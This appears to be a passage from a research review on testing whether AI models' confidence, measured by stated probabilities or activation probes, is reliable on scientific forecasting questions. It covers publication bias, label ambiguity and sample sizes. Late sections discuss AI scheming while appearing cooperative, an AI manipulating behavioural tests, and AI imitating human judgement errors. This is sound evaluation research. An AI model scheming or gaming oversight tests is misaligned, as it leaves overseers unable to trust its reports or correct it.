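The biology study comes closest to testing activations. Its researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three ways. Two versions state a probability, one immediately and one after reasoning, and training rewarded them for a good Brier score. The third replaces the part that produces words with a linear layer that reads the activations at the last token and outputs one number. This classifier has the same form as a probe, but the researchers present it as a trained model rather than a readout from a frozen one, so its results don't show what the original model's activations contained.

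The classifier ranked hypotheses best, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.752 for Claude Opus 5, the better of the two commercial models. It also had the best Brier score, 0.177 (always answering 50% would score 0.25). The versions that stated a probability were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.032 against 0.066. After training, reasoning before answering gave no advantage.

The researchers also used labelled examples to rescale the untrained models' stated probabilities, which brought their calibration close to that of the trained models. Much of the calibration gain from training therefore came from learning the right scale, and the same is probably true of the probes on forecasting questions.

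When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its Brier performance. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't. Calibration may have carried over partly because the researchers had balanced every field equally between supported and unsupported hypotheses, so the same confidence scale suited every field. In real use, that balance would differ between fields.

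### Journals mostly publish what worked

Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. A test made from published claims alone would therefore have a base rate of "yes" answers close to 100%. In Wu and colleagues' set, all 2,755 yes/no questions taken directly from abstracts have the answer "yes".

They dealt with this by adding 3,656 altered claims, which they labelled "no". One paper reported a thin film that blocked electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre. The altered question asks whether a method will reach 75. The effect on the scores was dramatic:

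| | Right on original claims | Right on altered claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 9% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 78% | 48% |

LLaMA 3.3 would have looked like an excellent forecaster if scored only on the original claims, because it answered "yes" to almost everything. The average shows that none of the models could tell real findings from altered ones.

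Scoring the original and altered claims separately also distorts calibration results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE on findings after its cutoff was 0.448 for the original claims and 0.193 for the altered ones. Most of that difference comes from its tendency to answer "no", which is nearly always wrong for the original claims and right for the altered ones.

Testers could pair each original claim with an altered version that shares its subject and most of its wording, then check whether a probe gives the true one a higher probability.

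The "no" label on an altered claim means only that the abstract doesn't support the claim. The claim could still be true, because Grok-3 checked it against one abstract and another group may have reached 75 decibels by the date in the question.

The other studies used different remedies. Two of the databases in the biology study come from large screens, which record a measurement whether or not the drug or gene had an effect. The third collects published genetic associations, so publication bias may still affect it. Balancing each field at 50% removed the base rate from the comparison, but it also made the test unlike the real mix of hypotheses.

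In AI papers, the new method usually beats the older ones, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer idea. To check for this, Wen and colleagues scored their system separately on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, and it did about equally well on both. The 35 unpublished ideas are an even better control, because researchers had tested them before any journal selected which results to publish.

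Selection also affects questions about timing. Wu and colleagues found that all six models predicted findings too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. They interpret this as a cautious bias. But the set includes only findings that had appeared by March 2026, so it leaves out comparable findings that take until 2028. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore seem to predict too late.

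### Findings that don't hold up

A published result can be wrong and may fail to replicate. If the label records what the paper claimed, the test penalises a model for justifiably low confidence in that claim.

Suppose 100 papers each report that a hypothesis held, but only 80 of the findings would hold up in a careful replication. One confidence readout gives 90% to those 80 findings and 30% to the other 20, while a second gives 95% to all 100.

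| | Brier score against the papers | Brier score against the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Readout that doubts the weak findings | 0.106 | 0.026 |
| Always 95% | 0.003 | 0.183 |

The first readout is much the better guide to what is true, but scoring against the papers would rank it far below a constant.

Wu and colleagues chose *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* partly to get rigorously validated findings. But peer review is weaker than rigorous validation, since reviewers judge a paper without repeating its experiments. None of the four studies based its labels on repeat experiments.

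Careful question wording can avoid part of the problem. SciPredict mostly asks what a particular team measured in a particular experiment, and the answer stays the same even if later work contradicts the finding. But the confidence then applies to the reported measurement, and a user who wants to know whether the underlying claim is true needs a different test.

Labels that depend on a threshold are fragile in the same way. In the drug database, a 42% rise in gene activity can count as support, but a 40% rise can't. Ordinary measurement noise could reverse many of these labels if the experiment were repeated. Testers could leave out results close to the threshold or score them separately.

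### Descriptions that give the finding away

Whoever writes the question has usually read the answer, and it's hard to describe an experiment without hinting at how it turned out. One SciPredict question asks what happened when lasers compressed a piece of copper. The first option is that the shock waves weren't flat. But according to the description, the researchers smoothed the lasers to produce uniform shocks, so a reader can rule that option out without knowing anything about the physics of copper.

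The choice of background facts can give away more of the answer. Another question asks which of two capuchin monkey species is more tolerant of others and better at solving puzzles. The right answer is that the white-faced capuchins score lowest on both. The background notes that the other species shows "notable social tolerance", a fact from earlier research that an expert who knew the result chose to include. Some of the three-point gain from background knowledge may therefore come from hindsight.

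Sehwag and colleagues had reviewers check that the wrong options were plausible and remove questions whose descriptions stated the answer. To measure how much the options helped, they also rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-response questions, and accuracy fell for nearly every model.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to reject wrong options that were too easy to eliminate. In a human check of 200 findings, this filter was least reliable on multiple-choice questions, and people would have removed about one in seven of the ones it kept. Some of the models' high scores on these questions may come from the way GPT-4o wrote the options.

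Wen and colleagues went furthest in looking for hints. They told the model that summarised each method to leave out any results. Authors often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the researchers took those descriptions from the rivals' own papers. Then they tested the trained system for shortcuts:

- They compared its accuracy on pairs where the longer description won and pairs where it lost, and found a slight bias towards longer ones.
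- They attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system's accuracy held up.
- They had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as more mathematics in one description, and found only small effects.

These checks matter more for a probe than for an untrained model. Wu and colleagues' models scored near chance on the yes/no questions, so they evidently weren't using hints in the wording, but a probe trained on thousands of the questions might learn to. The altered question about the thin film, for instance, is shorter than the original and leaves out details about flash drives and diodes. If altered claims tend to be less detailed, a probe could separate them from the originals without detecting anything about what the model knows. Training a small text classifier on the questions alone, as Paleka and colleagues did for news questions,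 would reveal this.

### When the outcome is a matter of interpretation

Few experiments end with a plain yes or no, so the tester has to decide what counts as right. For a number, that means choosing a margin. SciPredict accepts an answer within 10% for the optical modulator. For the duration of a rapid electrical change, it accepts 0.0022 seconds give or take 0.002, so the highest accepted value is 21 times the lowest.

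Neither question states how close an answer must be to count as correct. A model could be sure that the modulator drifted by "roughly 8 dB" and still be unable to judge how likely its answer was to be marked correct. This may be one reason the models' ratings were so uninformative, although the experts faced the same difficulty and their ratings were informative. Stating the margin in the question would remove the doubt.

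Judges disagree about how to score free-form answers. Three researchers scored 60 of the solutions that models had proposed for Wu and colleagues' questions, using the same instructions as the AI judge. The correlation between the human and AI scores was only 0.34. SciPredict splits an answer into separate criteria that are each either met or unmet, which leaves less room for opinion.

Even a yes/no question can be ambiguous. One paper concluded that, in a broad class of metal catalysts, the attraction between metal atoms matters more than the effect of the oxide underneath. In an altered question, Wu and colleagues asked whether a method would show this for particles smaller than two nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper through web search and answered "yes". Wu and colleagues counted this as an error because the abstract doesn't mention that size. But a reader could fairly argue that a general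 theory covers small particles too.

Their web-search experiment suggests that such cases are common. When models could search without a date limit, and so could find the papers themselves, GPT-5.4 got 96% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 60% of the yes/no questions. The best of the four models tested got 78% of the yes/no questions right. Some of the errors came from careless reading, and some searches may have missed the paper. Still, if a model can't reliably give the "right" answer with the source available, its failure without the source is weak evidence about its forecasting ability. Testers could give a model the paper in advance and drop the questions it still gets wrong.

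Wen and colleagues reduced ambiguity by comparing two methods only within one paper, where the conditions were most likely to match, and by leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Annotators then checked the labels against the papers. The most common mistake was misjudging whether a higher score was better, since a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacking models but bad in one about defending them. The researchers paid annotators a bonus for each error they caught in someone else's work and charged the person who had made it. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

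## How few research questions resolve, and ways to get more

Wen and colleagues had only 35 research ideas that had never appeared online, and a test that small can barely distinguish a good confidence readout from a poor one. Research questions whose answers no model could have read are scarce, and every way of getting more has drawbacks. Even a large supply would not show whether a readout that works on questions with answers also works on questions that never get one.

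### What a small sample can show

Suppose a readout has a true AUROC of 0.75. The measured value will vary from one set of questions to another, and a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 estimates by how much. Let A be the true AUROC, n₁ the number of right answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is:

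SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random right answers both get higher readouts than a random wrong one. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random right answer gets a higher readout than two random wrong ones. With A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643, so the SE for 18 right and 17 wrong answers is 0.083. About 95% of measured values would fall within 1.96 SEs of 0.75, which is a range from 0.59, close to chance, to 0.91, which looks excellent.

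| Test | 95% interval when the true AUROC is 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 35 questions, about half answered correctly | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 35 questions, 7 answered correctly | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| 100 questions, half answered correctly | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 300 questions, half answered correctly | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| The same 300 questions in 30 related groups of 10 | 0.64 to 0.86 |

The second row matters for research questions because models get most of them wrong. At 20% accuracy, as on SciPredict, a model gets only seven of 35 questions right.

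Comparing two readouts on the same questions also takes many questions. If the errors in their two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the SE of the difference is the same as the SE of one AUROC. One readout must then lead the other by about 0.055 with 300 questions, or 0.16 with 35, to exceed 1.96 SEs. The probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on two general-purpose models led stated confidence by a little under 0.10, so a test with 35 questions would usually have missed the difference.

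The last row of the table allows for questions that depend on each other. Ten questions about one paper may all turn on the same experiment. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 300 questions in groups of 10 and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 300/3.7, or about 81. Writing more questions about the same 30 papers would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 30/0.3 = 100. The formula applies to averages such as accuracy or the Brier score and is only a rough guide for AUROC.

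*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasting needs especially many questions because each event happens only once. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives them 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who gives them 60% has 0.22. On any single question, the better forecaster's score is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't. It takes about 320 questions for the expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, and about 660 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

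### Why research questions are scarce

Research claims often take years to settle. A tester who accepts only questions that resolve within three months will get questions about benchmark scores and product releases, and few about whether a theory is right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that people get better at forecasting by predicting, checking and adjusting, and that long-term questions allow few rounds of this.

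Many research questions also lack clear resolution criteria. "Does this probe detect deception?" has no deadline, agreed source or fixed form of answer. A tester could instead ask whether another team will measure an AUROC above 0.7 on a named dataset by December. That question can be resolved, but a "yes" wouldn't settle whether the probe detects deception.

Once questions resolve, they soon become unsuitable for testing newer models, because those models' training data may contain the answers. Bosse and colleagues' questions had all resolved by 31 December 2025, so the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoff is February 2026, could include every answer. Testers can save the search results from the forecast date and give them to later models, as Bosse and colleagues did, but that doesn't remove outcomes from a model's training data.

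Expiry also makes it harder to track progress. A comparison of two models can use only questions that resolved after both training cutoffs, so each generation of models needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. A research question that takes three years to resolve will usually still be open when the model it was meant to test is replaced.

### Questions written and resolved automatically

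Language models can write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 texts, a mix of news articles and revenue forecasts for large US companies. AI agents with web search turned these into 14,073 questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three and then removing duplicates left 1,499.

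In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up the outcomes. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent broke the ties. An expert then checked 100 questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have had no answer because the necessary data didn't exist. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves about 95% of questions correctly and that about 96% are well formed. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of its questions.

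The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The large set let Bosse and colleagues distinguish models with similar accuracy. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 against 0.155 for GPT-5 Mini, and GPT-5 scored better in 99% of random resamples.

Wrong labels make a good readout look slightly worse. If 5% of labels were reversed at random in a balanced set, a true AUROC of 0.75 would measure as about 0.725. This drop is small compared with the uncertainty from 300 questions, but it would matter when comparing two similar readouts.

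The questions may also be less independent than they look. GPT-5.2 judged 70% of the same-topic pairs it compared to be about completely different things. But 121 questions concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war, and many of those could depend on one ceasefire. With a correlation of just 0.05 between them, those 121 would count as about 17 independent questions.

Questions in the set about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A readout could score well by recognising that form of question, so testers would still need the controls for base rates.

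The main drawback is that news articles lead to more questions about current affairs than about science, as Bosse and colleagues acknowledge. The system accepts any text, so a tester could give it preprints or lists of registered clinical trials instead. But its filters keep only questions that an agent is almost certain to be able to resolve, which would probably exclude many of the most interesting research questions.

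### Experiments run to create labels

Testers can also create outcomes by running experiments themselves. No model can have memorised a result that didn't exist before the run, and the testers can keep the failures that journals rarely publish. Machine learning suits this approach because a computer can run many experiments in minutes or hours. Three studies from October 2026 used it on a useful scale.

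In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started from working solutions to eight past Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in building prediction models. Three AI models proposed changes to the code and ran them. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, which kept the outcomes from being mostly successes. One change added a second model and averaged the two sets of predictions, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

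Five models then predicted the score that each change would produce. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the 269 usable ideas. But in a task on identifying dog breeds, it predicted that one change would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, and the change raised it by 1.00.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, such as pretraining small language models or making a model generate text faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each held-out change would help. When it had no records of past experiments, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results averaged 0.51 across five settings. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the prompt included records from the same setting.

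*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of skill at designing experiments. In one part, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from four research tasks, using the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating the previous score gave a scaled error of 0.608. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and estimated that an error of at least 0.211 was unavoidable. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two numbers.

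| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 269 | 2,653 | 1,173 |
| Settings | 8 past competitions | 9 research settings | 4 research tasks |
| Repeat runs to measure noise | None | Not reported | 24 experiments, 9 times each |
| Access to the data | Public | Release planned | Tasks withheld |

None of the three studies asked the models for their confidence or trained a probe, but their data could support such a test. A tester could ask a model whether a change will improve the score, record its probability and activations, and use the result to label its answer correct or incorrect.

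At Opus 5.5's 82% accuracy, the 269 ideas would give about 221 right answers and 48 wrong ones. If the true AUROC were 0.75, the interval would run from 0.68 to 0.82. But the ideas come in 24 family trees, in which later changes build on earlier ones. With a correlation of 0.3 within each tree, they would be equivalent to about 66 independent ideas, and the interval would widen to about 0.62 to 0.88.

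Outside researchers would face another problem, because they can read activations only from models with public weights. In Bansal and colleagues' test, the two open models predicted much worse than the others, accounting for 13% and 18% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Giving models records of past experiments might help. Wang and colleagues found that with such records, even the weakest of 13 models, Mistral-Large-3, ranked changes better than the strongest model did without them (0.64 against 0.62). A probe on a model with records might only detect whether they contain a similar experiment, so testers should compare it with a simple method that looks up the nearest past result.

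Testers can repeat an experiment, unlike a political event, and use the results to set a target for the model's confidence. Many of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' data had effects so small that their direction might depend on how the data was divided. If a tester ran one such change nine times and it helped in seven of the runs, the target for the model's confidence that it helps would be about 78%. A single question of this kind can show that 75% was a better answer than 95%. The repeated runs still concern one experiment, so they can't replace a variety of questions.

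The cost depends on the experiment. Wang and colleagues' runs took 171,862 hours on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, or about 65 hours per experiment. Experiments averaged 18 hours in the pretraining setting that needed the least GPU time and 407 hours when they trained a model to write code. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 300 experiments at the 65-hour average would cost about $49,000. SciPredict's 405 expert-written questions cost almost seven times as much.

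Experiments also let testers control when their questions expire. Once Bansal and colleagues published their dataset, later models could train on it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which preserves the test but prevents other researchers from checking it. A tester could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the method and running new experiments for each new model.

Such experiments are less like the research that people find hardest to judge. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their tasks as "deliberately easy to verify", with scoring that usually takes less than 10 minutes. A model that gives good confidence estimates about which code change will raise a score may not give good estimates about what a surprising result means.

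### Models trained on data with an early cutoff

Testers could use a model with an older cutoff instead of finding newer questions. Redwood Research suggests testing whether AIs can reproduce past results, while controlling what they saw in training. If filtering the data is too difficult, developers could train a model from scratch on data with a very early cutoff.

A model trained only on text written through 2020 could be tested on years of resolved research questions at once, including slow ones such as whether a theory survived five years of experiments. The questions would remain usable because the model's cutoff wouldn't move. The tester could also choose fields where the answer became clear after a long period of confusion, since these resemble alignment research more than a competition with a scoreboard does.

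Training a capable model this way is expensive, and it is hard to keep later information out of old data. Web pages with early dates often contain later edits, as the studies of search leakage showed. Redwood Research also mentions distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model was trained on data about later events, its outputs could pass that information to the new model. The question writers would also have hindsight, since they would know which ideas from 2020 turned out to matter.

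The results would also apply directly only to the specially trained model. A probe's weights fit one network, so testers could not move the probe to the model people use. They could reuse choices such as which activations to pool and how to recalibrate the result, but they would have to check that these still worked.

Using existing old models could make the test easier to run, but they may be too weak for it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models did so badly that no automatic check could have told their attempts apart. An AUROC needs both right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether a model's confidence is informative if it gets almost everything wrong.

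### Unpublished research

Unpublished research can't be in a model's training data, whatever the cutoff date. Redwood Research points to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which study risks from advanced AI and hold unpublished work. Some of that work may resemble the research that is hardest to check, so testers could see whether an AI reproduces its findings or improves on them.

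This source includes conceptual questions that GPU experiments don't cover, and its questions stay usable as long as the work stays private. But the supply is small, and outside researchers can't check the test. A tester who sends the material to a company's servers also has to trust the company not to train on it.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a right answer. The label for an unpublished experiment is a measured result, but the label for an unpublished argument may be only the original researchers' conclusion. A model that disagreed with them might be wrong, or it might have found their mistake. High confidence in answers that match theirs would then show agreement with a particular group of experts, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an outcome.

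### Inference to questions that never resolve

These tests only use questions whose answers somebody can check, but people most need a trustworthy readout when nobody can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues describe one such case, a safety assessment that has to estimate the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If that system will also do safety research, the assessment must cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. A successful schemer would hide the evidence, so a wrong assessment might not be discovered until it was too late to correct.

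Suppose that 30% of research questions resolve, and that among those, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The readout looks calibrated at that confidence, but the test contains no information about the other 70% of questions. Across all the questions, the share of right answers at that confidence could be as low as 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, if every unresolved answer were wrong, or as high as 94%, if every one were right. Narrowing this range requires an argument that resolved and unresolved questions are alike, because collecting more questions of the kind that resolve doesn't narrow it.

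An AI's confidence may differ in reliability between tasks that can be checked and tasks that can't, because developers can reward correct answers on the first kind but often have to reward convincing answers on the second. Redwood Research warns that training or choosing models by human judgement may produce an AI that imitates that judgement, including its errors. Such an AI could be most confident where its mistakes persuade people most easily.

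Some questions become easier to judge with time. A strategy document may be hard to judge when it appears and easier six months later, once its predictions have come true or failed. But experts may still disagree after many years about whether an alignment research programme rests on the right concepts.

Redwood Research argues for forecasting as a test because the answers are easy to check, but producing them draws on abilities that hard-to-check work also needs. Its example is an AI that has not been trained to forecast but is given huge resources and told to forecast as well as possible. A good response might involve training a copy of itself for the task, allowing for the different data the copy had seen, and combining many sources of evidence sensibly. Doing this well without practice would show both strategic ability and a tendency to use it for the assigned task. The test requires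 keeping some data out of training, so that there are outcomes the AI doesn't know.

Hua's worry that forecasting skill may not carry over to judging one's own work has some basis. A forecaster can often start from how frequently similar events have happened. A researcher checking a new argument may have no frequency to start from, and the likely error is a flaw in the researcher's reasoning. Hua also doubts that there will be enough forecasting data to train against overconfidence. Training on a wider range of forecasts, such as clinical trials and the results of code changes, would provide more data and more variety, but still only from questions that resolve.

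A separate objection is that an AI could forecast honestly while people could check its forecasts and mislead them afterwards. Redwood Research assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming by other means, and says that its behavioural tests are unlikely to withstand an AI that tries to manipulate them. Probes might help, because they don't rely on the model's own reports. But Redwood Research notes that non-behavioural methods would also need to be tested in cases where the answer is known, and that there would need to be some reason to think they transfer. A confidence probe therefore faces the same gap between resolved and unresolved questions.

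Testers can study part of the gap by making a checkable task harder to check. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks from the models but kept it for themselves. They measured efficiency by comparing how much computing a model and a human expert needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

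A similar experiment on confidence would ask a model without access to the scoring method how likely its solution is to beat a given score. If its calibration were much worse than with access, its confidence might also be unreliable on work that nobody can score. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in the ordinary version of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much results varied between identical runs, while the best human researchers measured that variation and ignored improvements smaller than it.

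### Cross-validation and the cost of training on the tests

Redwood Research proposes that developers cross-validate across kinds of test by training an AI on some kinds, testing it on very different ones, and then swapping them. Researchers could do the same with a probe, training it on news forecasts, machine-learning experiments and laboratory results, testing it on unpublished research, and repeating this with each kind left out in turn. Success on every left-out kind would be better evidence of transfer than success on new questions of a familiar kind, where a probe can rely on the narrow cues found in earlier tests.

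Researchers could also arrange the questions by how hard they are to check. Redwood Research would ideally like a graph of how an AI's behaviour on hard-to-check tasks depends on the quality of oversight in training. Researchers could train a readout on questions that resolve within a week and test it on ones that took months or needed a panel of experts. If its calibration got steadily worse as questions became harder to check, that would be a reason to distrust it on questions harder to check than any in the test.

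Thousands of questions of five kinds provide only five tests of whether a confidence readout transfers to a new kind, and the kind that matters most may differ from all five.

Training an AI on a type of test question also makes the test less informative. If an AI is trained on forecasting, its score may show only that it has learned a technique for such questions. Redwood Research says the score then measures what the AI can do more than what it tends to do. Chandak and colleagues had enough news questions to train on about 52,000 and keep 302 for testing. Nobody has that many research questions, and any used for training can no longer be used for testing.

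Repeated testing can have the same effect without any training. Suppose researchers try 20 probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, on the same 35 questions and report the best score. If the probes' errors were independent, that score would average about 0.90. With 300 questions, it would average about 0.80. The real inflation would be smaller, because probes tested on the same questions tend to make similar errors. Redwood Research suggests choosing methods with one set of tests and checking whether performance drops on another set that has little in common with it.

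Redwood Research thinks it might be reasonable to train the final version of an AI on everything, including the questions previously kept for testing. It calls this somewhat risky, since nobody could then test the finished system on fresh questions of those kinds. It advises against doing so if small changes to the training process often cause problems, so developers would need to find that out first. The same caution applies to probes, because further training changes the model's activations and can make a probe's old weights and calibration wrong.
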